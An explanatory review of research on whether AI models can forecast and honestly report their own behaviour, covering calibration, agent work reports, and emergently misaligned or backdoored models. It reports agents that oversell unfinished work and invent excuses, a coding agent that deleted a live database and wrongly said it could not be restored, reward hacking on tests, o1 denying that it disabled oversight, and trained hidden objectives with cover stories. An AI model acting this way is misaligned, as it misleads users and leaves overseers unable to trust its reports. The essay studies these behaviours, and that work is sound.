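A model's forecasts may still contain a little information specific to that model. When models could see the exact questions, adding a model's own forecasts to data on other models' behaviour improved predictions of what it would do, mainly on demographic bias and sycophancy. The improvement could come from self-knowledge, or from a better general understanding of the questions than the other models had.

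Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a general picture of AI assistants from their training text, and that nothing in training rewards them for tracking their own tendencies. This would explain why the models' answers are both stable and generic. If this is right, a model that says "I sometimes agree with users too readily" is describing chatbots in general rather than reporting its own tendencies.

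### The flattering bias

Asking a model about itself rather than about a generic AI agent changes its answer but does not make it more accurate. On the six tests where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models estimated their own rate at 15 percentage points below the rate they gave for the generic agent. On the knowledge test, where a high score is good, they rated themselves higher than the generic agent. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the final results, so it is exploratory. They had predicted in advance that models would understate their measured rates, and the models did.

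The wording of the answers suggests how this happens. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72% of their forecasts about themselves from a description were exactly zero, compared with 49% of their forecasts about AI agents. Models tend to answer "Would you do this?" with a statement of policy, such as "I would not", but when asked about a typical assistant they tend to estimate how often the behavior happens.

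Denials were most uniform on the tool-misuse test, which offers an agent a forbidden tool and increases the pressure to use it. Every model Blandfort and Pawar tested said it would never use the tool. GPT-5.5's denial was accurate on the cases they scored, but other models used the tool often. On average, the denials understated the measured rate by 42 points. Well-behaved and badly behaved models gave the same denial, so it had a likelihood ratio of about 1 and did not help the researchers tell them apart.

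Models might know their faults and hide them. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar used a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects. They asked models only how many items on a list applied to them, so that the models never had to admit to any particular one. The smaller models' forecasts were no better with this method, which suggests that reluctance to admit faults isn't the main problem. But the study can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting, or show whether models behaved better because they recognised a test.

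### Larger models and extra training

In the four tests that allowed a fair comparison, the correlation between models' direct self-reports and their behaviour was only 0.02 higher for frontier models than for smaller ones. The uncertainty runs from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible. Where frontier models did predict their own behaviour better, they also predicted other models' behaviour better, so their advantage may come from a better general theory of AI assistants rather than better self-knowledge.

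Training a model on its own record can change the behaviour it is learning to predict. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on how often they said yes to various kinds of question. The models got better at forecasting this tendency, but the training also changed it, by about 27 percentage points in Llama and 5 in Google's Gemma. A model changed in this way partly describes its old behaviour. A developer could measure the new behaviour and train again, but each round may change it further. The gains also didn't carry over broadly to other behaviours.

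The same study helps show where the disagreement with Binder lies. Blandfort and Pawar repeated his kind of training, in which a model learns to predict a feature of its next reply, such as the second word. Llama's accuracy rose from 46% to 74%, but the correlation for its direct forecasts of its general tendencies hardly changed, from +0.18 to +0.19. A model can evidently learn to predict a single reply without learning to predict how it usually behaves.

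Blandfort and Pawar offer a tentative explanation. The information needed to predict a reply may already be present in the computation that produces it, so training only has to connect that information to the answer. A rate across hundreds of situations, however, isn't present in any one computation. On this account, Binder's result and theirs can both be right. The explanation is also compatible with a model being able to detect something in its current processing, which is what Lindsey's experiments test.

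Researchers still dispute whether models have privileged access even to single answers, and the newer results conflict. *Would this change your answer?* applied the comparison between self-trained and cross-trained models to two small models and found that the cross-trained model did as well as the self-trained one. *Can LLMs Introspect?* found that a simple statistical formula applied to the input text matched the models' performance in the tests it studied, so success in those tests doesn't require introspection.

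*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by contrast, found that models' explanations of their own behaviour helped another model predict that behaviour better than explanations written by outside models did, even when the outside models were stronger. Some of this advantage could come from a model's access to its own written reasoning, but Gemma 3 also had the advantage and produces no such reasoning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence on privileged access mixed. That seems fair for single answers, but the evidence for general tendencies is much less encouraging.

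### Forecasting refusals

Models do much better at predicting whether they will refuse a request. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested four models on 300 requests about ten sensitive topics, from harmless to clearly harmful, with two paraphrases of each. The 50 clearly harmful requests came from AdvBench, an existing test set. Gondil asked each model whether it would refuse a request, then made the same request in a fresh conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 95.7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 93.0%, GPT-5.2 88.9% and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0%.

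These scores are high in large part because many of the requests were easy to predict. Two thirds of the requests ranged from safe to borderline, and the models refused only 0.3% of the borderline ones, so a forecaster who always predicted compliance would have done very well on that part. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 79% on requests that a model refused only sometimes, which are the cases where users most need a forecast.

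Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly predicted refusal 60 times and compliance only 3 times, so it overstated its own caution, which fits the flattering bias. GPT-5.2 erred about equally in both directions, and made 80% of its errors at the highest confidence. Sonnet 4.5's confidence ratings were more reliable. It was right 98.3% of the time when it gave its top rating, which it did for 85% of requests. The scores also depend on what counts as a refusal. If partial refusals don't count, GPT-5.2's accuracy drops to 57%.

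Gondil didn't test whether another model, or the same model asked about assistants in general, would have forecast the refusals equally well. Most models have learned that assistants are likely to refuse a request for help with a bomb, so the result may again reflect general knowledge. That matters less to a user who only wants to know whether a request will go through than to a developer who hopes that a model can report where its own safeguards are unusual.

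### Describing a character

The studies so far ask a model to predict its behaviour in particular situations. People also ask broader questions, such as whether a model is cautious or wordy, and compare different models' answers. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested whether those comparisons match how the models behave.

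Earlier studies had given models personality questionnaires written for humans, so a mismatch between answers and behaviour might only have shown that the questions didn't suit machines. Contreras wrote 300 new items about things that chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. He put each item to 25 models 30 times and found that the answers grouped into five traits. He then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary user prompts and had 151 people rate 300 of them.

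The models described themselves very consistently, but their descriptions barely correlated with human ratings, at 0.09 on average. People could see real differences in how guarded the models were, yet their ratings correlated with self-described guardedness at −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The correlation was highest for wordiness, at 0.40, though with only 25 models even that could be due to chance.

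The sample is a real weakness, because the 25 models include several from the same developers and the replies came from only 20 prompts. People also agreed with each other only modestly when they rated single replies. But their ratings of whole models were reliable enough to reveal a strong relationship if one existed. These ratings also agreed fairly well with those by other AI models (0.51).

Those AI raters can mislead anyone who uses them as a cheap check on self-reports. On how responsive and helpful a model was, self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the AI ratings but only 0.18 with the human ones, so a developer who used AI raters alone would have concluded that the models described themselves rather well.

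### When the wording changes

A good self-report should stay the same if the wording around it changes and the facts don't. Szeider (2026) tested this in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* with GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. He gave each model an impossible task, submitting data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason. At each step, the model had to rate its strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

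The model could also use a tool described as clearing its internal state and returning it to a neutral baseline. The tool only returned a message saying it had worked. After using it, models lowered their strain ratings by an average of 1.17 points, although they were no closer to finishing the task. A tool with a neutral description had a much smaller effect. Szeider then told the models to ignore the soothing language and report only on progress. Gemini and Grok still lowered their ratings after using the tool. Claude stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a clear result.

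Szeider points out that the reports might be accurate in a sense. The tool's description may change something inside the model, just as a patient who takes a sugar pill may really feel less pain. Either way, the rating is a poor guide to how the task is going. The experiment covered only ten runs per model in each condition, and it tested reports about the present rather than forecasts.

Forecasts can be just as sensitive to wording. In one check by Blandfort and Pawar, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite forecast that it would pick an overvalued wrong answer 75% of the time. When the prompt was explicit that this meant choosing a wrong answer for points, the forecast fell to zero. Contreras found that models ranked quite differently on a trait depending on whether he asked about it directly or through a short scenario. Anyone who relies on a self-report should therefore ask in several ways and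 disregard answers that change with the phrasing.

### What an admission adds

If models usually describe themselves too favorably, an admission of a fault is less likely to be an exaggeration. That makes it seem more believable, much as a statement against interest does in court, but an admission isn't informative just because it is rare.

If training makes models less likely to say anything bad about themselves, an admission of a fault becomes better evidence only if the training suppresses false admissions proportionally more than true ones. Suppose that 20% of models with a certain fault would admit to it, and 10% of models without the fault would also claim to have it. The likelihood ratio is 2. If training halves both figures, to 10% and 5%, the ratio is still 2. If they fell to 15% and 2% instead, the ratio would be 7.5.

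The experiments give little sign that this happens in general. Blandfort and Pawar tried prompts that made it easier to admit to bad behaviour, such as slang and a reassurance that models do this all the time. One prompt drew informative admissions about tool misuse from Llama 4 Maverick, with a correlation of about +0.47, but not from the other models they tried. Across all the prompts, getting models to admit to more made their forecasts less accurate.

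Even a model that sincerely admits a fault may name the wrong one. On the sycophancy test, some models rated themselves strongest in the subjects where they gave in most. These were ordinary models, and models that researchers have fine-tuned to be misaligned may describe themselves differently. If an ordinary model says it tends to give in on questions of law, a developer has some reason to test it for sycophancy, but should test other subjects too.

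## Does a model know when its answer or its work is wrong?

Users often want to know whether a model's answer is right, or whether a coding agent did the work it reports. A model has more evidence for judging this than for forecasting its own behaviour. It can reread the question and its answer, and an agent can usually also see a record of the commands it ran and their output.

### Scoring stated confidence

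A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. To test this, researchers can collect 100 answers that a model gave at 80% confidence and count how many are correct.

| Right answers, out of 100 given at 80% confidence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 95 | Underconfident |
| 80 | Calibrated |
| 60 | Overconfident |

Calibration alone doesn't tell a user which answers to check. A model that gets 80% of its answers right and states 80% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether an answer is right or wrong. The user also needs confidence to be higher when the answer is right, which psychologists call resolution. One way to measure it is to calculate how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

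### Where "models know what they know" comes from

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) is an important source for the claim that language models partly know what they know. The researchers worked at Anthropic with models that are small by today's standards. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities that the largest models gave to the options matched how often those options were right. The researchers also had a model answer open questions, then asked it whether each answer was true or false and recorded the probability it gave to "True". Answers given a probability above 50% were right more often than the model's answers in general.

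"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" also reports limits to models' self-knowledge. Models became less accurate and less well calibrated when one answer option was replaced with "none of the above". They also tended to overestimate how plausible their own answers were. When models were trained on trivia to predict whether they could answer a question, the skill carried over only partly to mathematics and code, where their predictions were poorly calibrated.

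Kadavath and colleagues mainly studied probabilities that they calculated from the model, but a chatbot's user sees only its words, which can express a different level of confidence. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025), every model tested stated a confidence above 80% whether it was right or wrong. The probability that a model gave to its chosen option did provide some information about likely errors, because it was more often above 80% when the answer was right.

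### How good are the stated figures?

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on trivia, logic, reading and other questions. Their stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%.

The models were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. In one test, they were given a person's sex and an age the person had already reached. They guessed the age at which the person would die and estimated the chance that the guess was close enough. US life tables give the true chance. When the guess had to be within one year, the models estimated a 34% chance of success, but the true chance was about 10%. When it had to be within twenty years, they estimated 81%, and the true chance was 92%. Their confidence rose as the questions got easier, but by much less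 than their true chance of success, so a user who relies on it is least protected on the hardest questions.

Models that reason step by step before answering did much better on this test. They claimed 53.5% on average and achieved 54.2%, while the other models claimed 66.5% and achieved 52.8%. Developers have since replaced nearly all of these models, and the nine-point gap may overstate the problem in newer ones that reason. But it may understate the problem on many real questions, whose difficulty is less obvious than that of guessing a lifespan to within a year.

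### After a bad round

People who struggle through a quiz usually have some idea afterwards that it went badly. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots do too. They gave people and chatbots five tasks: predicting American football games, predicting Oscar winners, guessing what quick sketches depicted, answering trivia, and answering questions about an unnamed university, such as which sports team had the better grades. In the last three tasks, both people and chatbots estimated their scores before and after the main round. Here are the averages for the sketches and the trivia.

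| Task | Participant | Estimate before | Actual score | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| | ChatGPT | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| 22 trivia questions | People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| | ChatGPT | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude Sonnet | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| | Claude Haiku | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 |

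The participants got no feedback on how they had done in the main round, so they could correct their estimates only from their own sense of their performance. Gemini recognised fewer than one sketch in twenty, then raised its estimate from 10 to more than 14.

ChatGPT and Gemini failed to lower their estimates after doing badly, but Haiku lowered its estimate in both of its tasks, and the new estimate was more accurate each time. The university's own article, Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, therefore goes too far in reporting that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations. On the trivia, people were about right beforehand and too pessimistic afterwards. All of these chatbots are old by now; the newest dates from early 2025.

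Haiku's trivia results also show why resolution matters. Its final estimate of how many answers were wrong was off by only half a question, but its resolution score was 0.48, which means its confidence in each answer didn't help identify the wrong ones. People scored 0.50, so their confidence in a particular answer was also uninformative on these questions. Sonnet did better, with a score of 0.65.

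### What "I'm not sure" is worth

Results from a nursing exam can be used to estimate how much a user learns when a model expresses doubt about its answer. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* (2025), four AI systems, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, each answered 237 questions and rated their confidence. The researchers counted ratings of 8 or more as high.

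Taken together, the four systems got 224 of 948 answers wrong, or 24%. They gave a lower rating to only 28 answers, and 18 of those (64%) were wrong. Of the 920 answers with high ratings, 206 (22%) were wrong. That is close to the overall rate, so a high rating is little reason to skip checking an answer. The 64% is rough, because there were few low ratings and the systems differed. But low ratings were much more informative than high ones, which supports Cash's advice in Bittel's article to ask a chatbot how confident it is when the question is important, and to take low confidence as a good sign that the answer can't be trusted.

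The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* offers two explanations for why models rarely express doubt. They may not recognise that an answer is wrong, or they may have been trained to please people, who like firm answers. The medical results fit the second explanation somewhat better, since the probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But a model may be unable to turn those probabilities into words without special training, so the results don't settle the question.

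### Agents that oversell their work

The same silence does more harm when an agent works alone for hours and then writes a report. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes agents that skip the harder parts of a task, claim to have finished, and leave out or play down what went wrong. One agent ran a script to set up new computers, got error messages and reported that the job was done. Greenblatt discovered the failure when he tried to use the computers. He writes that he almost never sees an agent volunteer that it may have done a poor job.

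Yet when he asks "did you complete the full instructions?", the agent typically replies immediately that it did not. In another case, he asked an agent to convert a program to a different way of running tasks. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions but never made the program use them, and described this as keeping the old versions for compatibility. When asked whether it had made the change, it said it had not.

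This is the experience of one researcher, Greenblatt, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He warns that he gives agents unusually hard tasks whose results are difficult to check. He also thought it about 70% likely that the problem would shrink greatly within a year, but the measurements now available on newer models are not encouraging.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service or check a collection of proofs. They tested twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on file sets small enough to fit in every model's context window. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%).

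| What the agent reported in the 774 incomplete reviews | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed to have reviewed everything | 409 | 53% |
| Did not mention the gap | 213 | 28% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 20% |

Claude Opus 5 admitted that its review was incomplete in 25 of 61 incomplete reviews, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 3 of 78. Grok 4.6 seldom made an outright false claim, but about two thirds of the time it didn't mention that its review was incomplete. Agents that made false claims missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read something from every file.

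The file-review study covered only one kind of job and used an AI judge to sort the reports into categories. Misreporting was less frequent in real projects, but still common. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports that agents had written for software developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a typical case, an agent added code to create some missing database tables and assured the developer that the tables would now exist. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent then re-examined its code and found that the code skipped every instruction to create a table, because each one began with a comment.

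### Volunteering a fault and conceding one

Agents seem to admit a gap in their work far more readily when someone asks about it than when nobody does. The way developers train them probably explains much of the difference.

Suppose a grader used in training gives 1 point for work that looks complete, half a point for unfinished work that the agent reports honestly, and nothing if it catches the agent hiding a gap. If the grader catches 30% of hidden gaps, hiding one scores 0.7 points on average and admitting it scores 0.5. Admitting a gap scores higher only if the grader catches more than half of the hidden ones. Automatic tests may catch that many in simple programming, but a grader is likely to miss more in research or writing. This fits Greenblatt's observation that overselling is worst where work is hard to check, and he also blames badly designed rewards. Careless graders make overselling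 worse. Yang and colleagues cite a model that was trained to predict what an agent's tools would return and learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. An AI judge gave these predictions higher scores, although they were no more accurate.

A direct question sends the model back to a record that contains the answer, and a flat denial would contradict that record. METR found the same willingness in models that had cheated on its tests by exploiting bugs in the scoring code. According to *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the models showed that they understood users would not want this and disavowed cheating when asked. They evidently already knew what was wrong with it, which makes their failure to mention it more worrying.

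A model can admit a fault without privileged access to its workings. Greenblatt suspects that Opus 4.5's explanation of why it stopped early is little more informative than another AI's reading of the same transcript. A correct reading is enough for a user who only wants to know whether the tests ran.

Users also can't count on agents to admit that their work is wrong or incomplete. To stop agents quitting early, Greenblatt required them to print a sentence declaring the task thoroughly complete before they could exit, and they sometimes printed it when it was false. When an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, agents made excuses, such as time limits that didn't exist. They were more forthcoming with a human. Yang and colleagues can't say how often agents concede, because they collected disputed claims only from cases where the agent had conceded. Neither they nor Smyth and colleagues measured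 how often an agent that has done everything asked of it would confess anyway, which is needed to calculate the likelihood ratio of a confession.

### What "I did not verify this" is worth

When an agent volunteers that it did not run the tests or read a file, a user should generally believe it, because an agent trained on rewards like those above has little to gain from making this up. But the agent's report may still have other gaps that it didn't mention.

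The lack of such a remark is very weak evidence that the work is complete. In the file reviews, 622 incomplete runs produced a report that mentioned no gap. Even if all 366 runs that covered every file also mentioned none, 63% of the reports without an admission would come from incomplete reviews, compared with 68% of all runs. The instructions had asked the agents to explain how they chose the scope of their review, but this general invitation to be open about limits was evidently not enough. A specific question such as "Which files did you not open?" would probably reveal more.

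Asking takes one message, which is less work than discovering the problem later. In the cases Yang and colleagues traced, dealing with a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's working time. Some of that effort went into repairs that asking earlier would not have prevented.

### When the admission is false

In July 2025, an AI coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. When he asked about restoring it, the agent told him that was impossible. He tried the restore function himself and it worked, according to Ars Technica's *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025).

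The agent was right that it had deleted the database but wrong that the data couldn't be recovered. The record of its commands could confirm the deletion, but not whether the data was recoverable, which depended on Replit's backup system. Both statements sounded like frank admissions from an agent with no reason to make itself look worse, so a user might have believed the second because the first was true. Greenblatt describes a similar habit in agents that fail at a hard task and then claim, without good grounds, that it can't be done. Such a claim can serve as an excuse, since an agent is less likely to be blamed for failing at an impossible task.

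The way a user asks can make such errors more likely. Ars Technica's article argues that someone who asks whether the agent has just destroyed everything is more likely to be told that it has, because the model produces text that fits the mood of the question. In an extreme case, described in the blog post *chatgpt will apologize for anything*, the blogger told ChatGPT that it had once urged her company to hire a giraffe as chief executive. No such conversation had happened, but ChatGPT apologised for the advice. Even a routine request can suggest that something is wrong. When Greenblatt once asked an agent to look for issues in work that had none, it repeatedly asked him where the issue was.

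An admission is weaker evidence if a leading question prompted it, just as a confession is weaker evidence if it was made under pressure. Asking "What are the ways to restore this database?" is therefore better than asking "Is everything gone?", but trying the restore function is better than asking either question. False alarms can also do harm. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he would have given up on data that he could still recover.

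## Do models with harmful tendencies admit to them?

A user can check a coding agent's claim to have run the tests against its command log, but there is no similar record of whether a model has a harmful tendency. Researchers therefore create one by fine-tuning a model on examples of some behaviour. They confirm that the model now behaves that way, then ask it about itself without showing it the examples.

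An ordinary model's answers are harder to interpret because they may describe chatbots in general, with the flattering bias that Blandfort and Pawar measured. When researchers train a harmful tendency into a model, they can ask it the same question before and after the training. The training hardly changes the model's general knowledge of chatbots, so a different answer probably comes from the training. Researchers can also measure how often models without the tendency falsely admit to it.

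The drawback is that planted tendencies are artificial. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites findings that some results from models with planted tendencies depend strongly and unpredictably on training details. A tendency that emerges by accident in a commercial model may be harder or easier for the model to describe.

### Risky bets and insecure code

Betley and colleagues (2025) introduced this kind of test in *Tell me about yourself*. In one experiment, they trained models on examples that showed risky choices without describing them, such as taking a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller but certain one. According to Lindsey, a trained model answered "Risk-seeking" when asked about its predisposition. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes another model from the same work that had learned to write code with security flaws and could state, "The code I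 write is insecure".

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated these experiments on smaller models. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models described their tendency correctly in all answers about risk and 82% of those about code. Some of the questions were leading. In one, the model was told that it had been fine-tuned to choose between lotteries in a particular way and asked to guess which way.

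A further experiment suggests that the models weren't just guessing, because their answers depended on which tendency the researchers had planted. Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced most of the training's effect by adding a single fixed pattern to a model's internal activity. When they added the pattern for insecure code and asked about risk, only about 11% of the answers reported a taste for risk.

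Lindsey thinks the risk result requires privileged access. A simpler possibility is that a single internal tendency towards risk affects both which lottery the model picks and which word it uses to describe itself. The self-description would then be accurate without any self-examination, but only if the training changed the model's words along with its behaviour.

Random preferences make a harder test, because a model can't guess them from common sense. Plunkett and colleagues, whose work Lindsey describes, trained GPT-4o to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for different attributes, and it could report the weights accurately. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) repeated this with models of up to 32 billion parameters and found signs of accurate reports only in the largest. That model learned to act on the preferences before it could report them faithfully, so a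 model can evidently have a tendency before it is able to admit to it.

### Emergent misalignment

The risk-seeking models described roughly what their examples had shown. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on narrow harmful or faulty examples becomes harmful in areas the examples never covered. The training data may be as innocuous as wrong answers to trivia questions. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) used a set in which the capital of Latvia is Paris. Another model trained on wrong trivia recommended making threats when asked about intimidation in personal relationships.

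*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) discusses one explanation, the persona selection model, in which a language model learns to imitate many characters from its training text and later training selects one of them as the assistant. Harmful training examples are evidence that the assistant is a malicious character, so the model acts like one elsewhere too.

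The model that recommended threats comes from *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, a study published in February 2026 by Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong trivia answers or 6,000 pieces of insecure code, then tried to realign the models by retraining them on correct answers or secure code.

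The researchers measured harmfulness by giving each model 320 provocative prompts, collecting ten replies to each and scoring the worst of the ten. They measured self-assessment by asking the model whether it was, for example, good or evil, honest or dishonest, harmless or harmful. The model answered by choosing a word, giving a number or rating a statement. In a fourth format, they told the model that harmless agents answer in French and harmful ones in German, and noted which language it used. They also asked what it would do in hypothetical situations. All scores below run from 0 (best) to 1 (worst) and are averages over the three sizes.

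| Models | Harmfulness | Self-rating | Harmful intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Trained on wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| The same, realigned | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Trained on insecure code | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| The same, realigned | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between harmfulness and self-rating was 0.79. This is far higher than the correlations for ordinary models, though these 15 models differ much more from one another.

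Part of the rise in the code-trained models' self-rating, from 0.04 to 0.38, could be confusion. A model that answered at random would score about 0.5, and Vaugrante and colleagues note that these models often produced random or irrelevant output. The trivia-trained models scored above 0.5, so random answers can't explain their result. But they had learned to answer questions wrongly, and may have called themselves evil as another wrong answer.

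In the full-size model trained on trivia, realignment lowered harmfulness from 0.80 to 0.18 and the self-rating from 0.69 to 0.06. In the smallest model, the self-rating fell from 0.65 to 0.14, but harmfulness fell only from 0.73 to 0.60. The harmfulness score counts only the worst of ten replies, so the self-rating may have described a typical reply more fairly. But a developer who used the self-rating to check the realignment would have approved a model whose worst replies were nearly as harmful as before.

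### Harmful models that claim to be safe

In April 2026, Weckauff and colleagues reported a larger gap between self-report and behaviour. They trained Qwen 2.5 32B, an openly available model, on six kinds of harmful data. They then showed each resulting model descriptions of two AI systems, one clearly aligned and one clearly misaligned, and made it choose which it resembled more.

Models trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports chose the misaligned system 96% to 100% of the time. Models trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice always chose the aligned one, but the legal and security models were as harmful as the three that admitted to being misaligned. Over ten attempts per question, the legal model gave at least one harmful reply to 92% of the questions, the security model to 97% and the code model to 65%. The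 range for the three models that chose the misaligned system was 87% to 93%.

The models also differed in how often they recognized their own replies as typical of them. Weckauff and colleagues showed each model one of its real replies next to an invented reply that took the opposite position, and asked which it would be more likely to write. The financial model picked its own reply 99% of the time when that reply was very harmful. The code model picked its own harmful replies only 14% of the time, but its own harmless ones 97% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar but smaller difference between types of training data.

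| | Vaugrante and colleagues | Weckauff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4.1 in three sizes | Qwen 2.5 32B, with some tests repeated on Llama 3.1 70B |
| Harmful training data | Wrong trivia; insecure code | Financial, medical, sports, legal and security advice; insecure code |
| Realignment | Yes | No |
| Self-report | Ratings and stated intentions | Ratings, a choice between two descriptions, and recognition of the model's own replies |

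The two studies share an author and much of their method, and their results conflict less than they seem to. The three Qwen models that claimed to be safe rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41 on the scale from aligned to misaligned, up from 0.04 before training. The code-trained GPT-4.1 models averaged 0.40 on the same scale. A developer who compared ratings before and after training would have noticed a change in both studies, but one who only asked the Qwen models which system they resembled would have concluded that three very harmful models were safe.

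The February study therefore supports using self-ratings as a warning sign during training, when an earlier version of the model is available for comparison. The April study shows why a model's claim to be safe is poor evidence on its own. If half of all harmful models choose the aligned description, as three of these six did, and nearly all harmless models choose it too, then a model with a 20% chance of being harmful still has about an 11% chance after choosing it. The true figure could be quite different, because researchers chose the six data sets rather than sampling from the faults that real models have.

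Weckauff and colleagues also doubt that even the accurate admissions come from introspection. A model that has taken on a malicious character can call itself malicious because that character would. In a preliminary analysis, they found that harmful behaviour and self-assessment correspond to nearly unrelated patterns of internal activity, which may be why training can change one with little effect on the other.

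### Training models to confess

If models don't reliably admit to bad tendencies, developers could try to train them to. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In each one, the model answered a factual question, wrongly in half the cases, and then said truthfully whether its answer was right. They then gave the trained model longer tasks with a hidden objective. In one, the model had to arrange travel for a group while secretly booking only American Airlines flights, even though these cost far more.

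Without the extra training, the model always denied having a hidden objective. With it, the model nearly always admitted to one, despite orders to keep it secret, and falsely admitted to one at most 1% of the time when it had none. The combined score for catching real objectives and avoiding false alarms rose from 0 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The model still pursued the hidden objectives about as successfully as before. It also followed its developer's instructions less often when a user's request conflicted with them, 61% of the time instead of 72%.

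The hidden objective was written in the model's instructions, so the model could confess by repeating what it had just read. Li and colleagues warn that the gains may not carry over to objectives a model has learned in training, since it may be unable to describe them.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained several hundred versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have known behaviours. They used these models to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe what it has learned. They then attached the adapter to 56 other models that had been trained to have hidden bad behaviours and not to confess them. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 gave at least one correct description of their behaviour.

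The adapter did less well on a model trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. The model reported 16 of its 52 related behaviours with the adapter, compared with 2 without it. One of the 16 had developed without direct training. But the model never stated the behaviours' shared goal, which was to get high scores. A developer who had only the list might correct the 16 behaviours and leave their cause in place.

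Kutsyk and Zieliński came closer to testing tendencies that nobody planted. They trained a separate adapter for each model using that model's own training data. One model was trained only to give wrong trivia answers but began giving false answers much more widely. An AI judge classified 420 of its 500 self-reports as describing this wider habit. Independent raters accepted only about 30% of the reports the judge had put in that category across the experiments, so the true number is probably much lower. Still, some reports described behaviour that was not obvious from the training data.

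These results suggest that training a model to confess can partly carry over to tendencies that develop from planted ones. They are weaker evidence about accidental faults in commercial models, where the developer has no known answer to check a confession against.

### Why silence proves little

A model with a reason to hide a tendency would not volunteer it. When instructed to keep quiet, GPT-4.1 denied its objective every time. Li and colleagues also cite a study in which OpenAI's o1 usually kept denying harmful acts it had just carried out, such as disabling oversight, when asked about them. These experiments don't show how often models conceal things without such instructions or pressure.

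A developer also can't tell from a denial whether the model is hiding something or can't describe it. The Qwen models that called themselves aligned had no instruction to lie. Extra honesty training might help with concealment, but it can't make a model report what it can't describe. In both cases, a developer needs to test the behaviour directly. The test needs repeating, because Weckauff and colleagues found many more harmful replies in ten attempts than in one.

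### Admissions that match no behaviour

Models can also admit to things that aren't true. Li and colleagues began Claude Sonnet 4's answers with words such as "My secret objective is". This worked very well at getting the model to reveal its real hidden objective when it had no other to mention. When they also gave it a harmless false objective as a cover story, the model mentioned the false one in at least 97% of interrogations, often with invented details, before giving the real one in its last answer.

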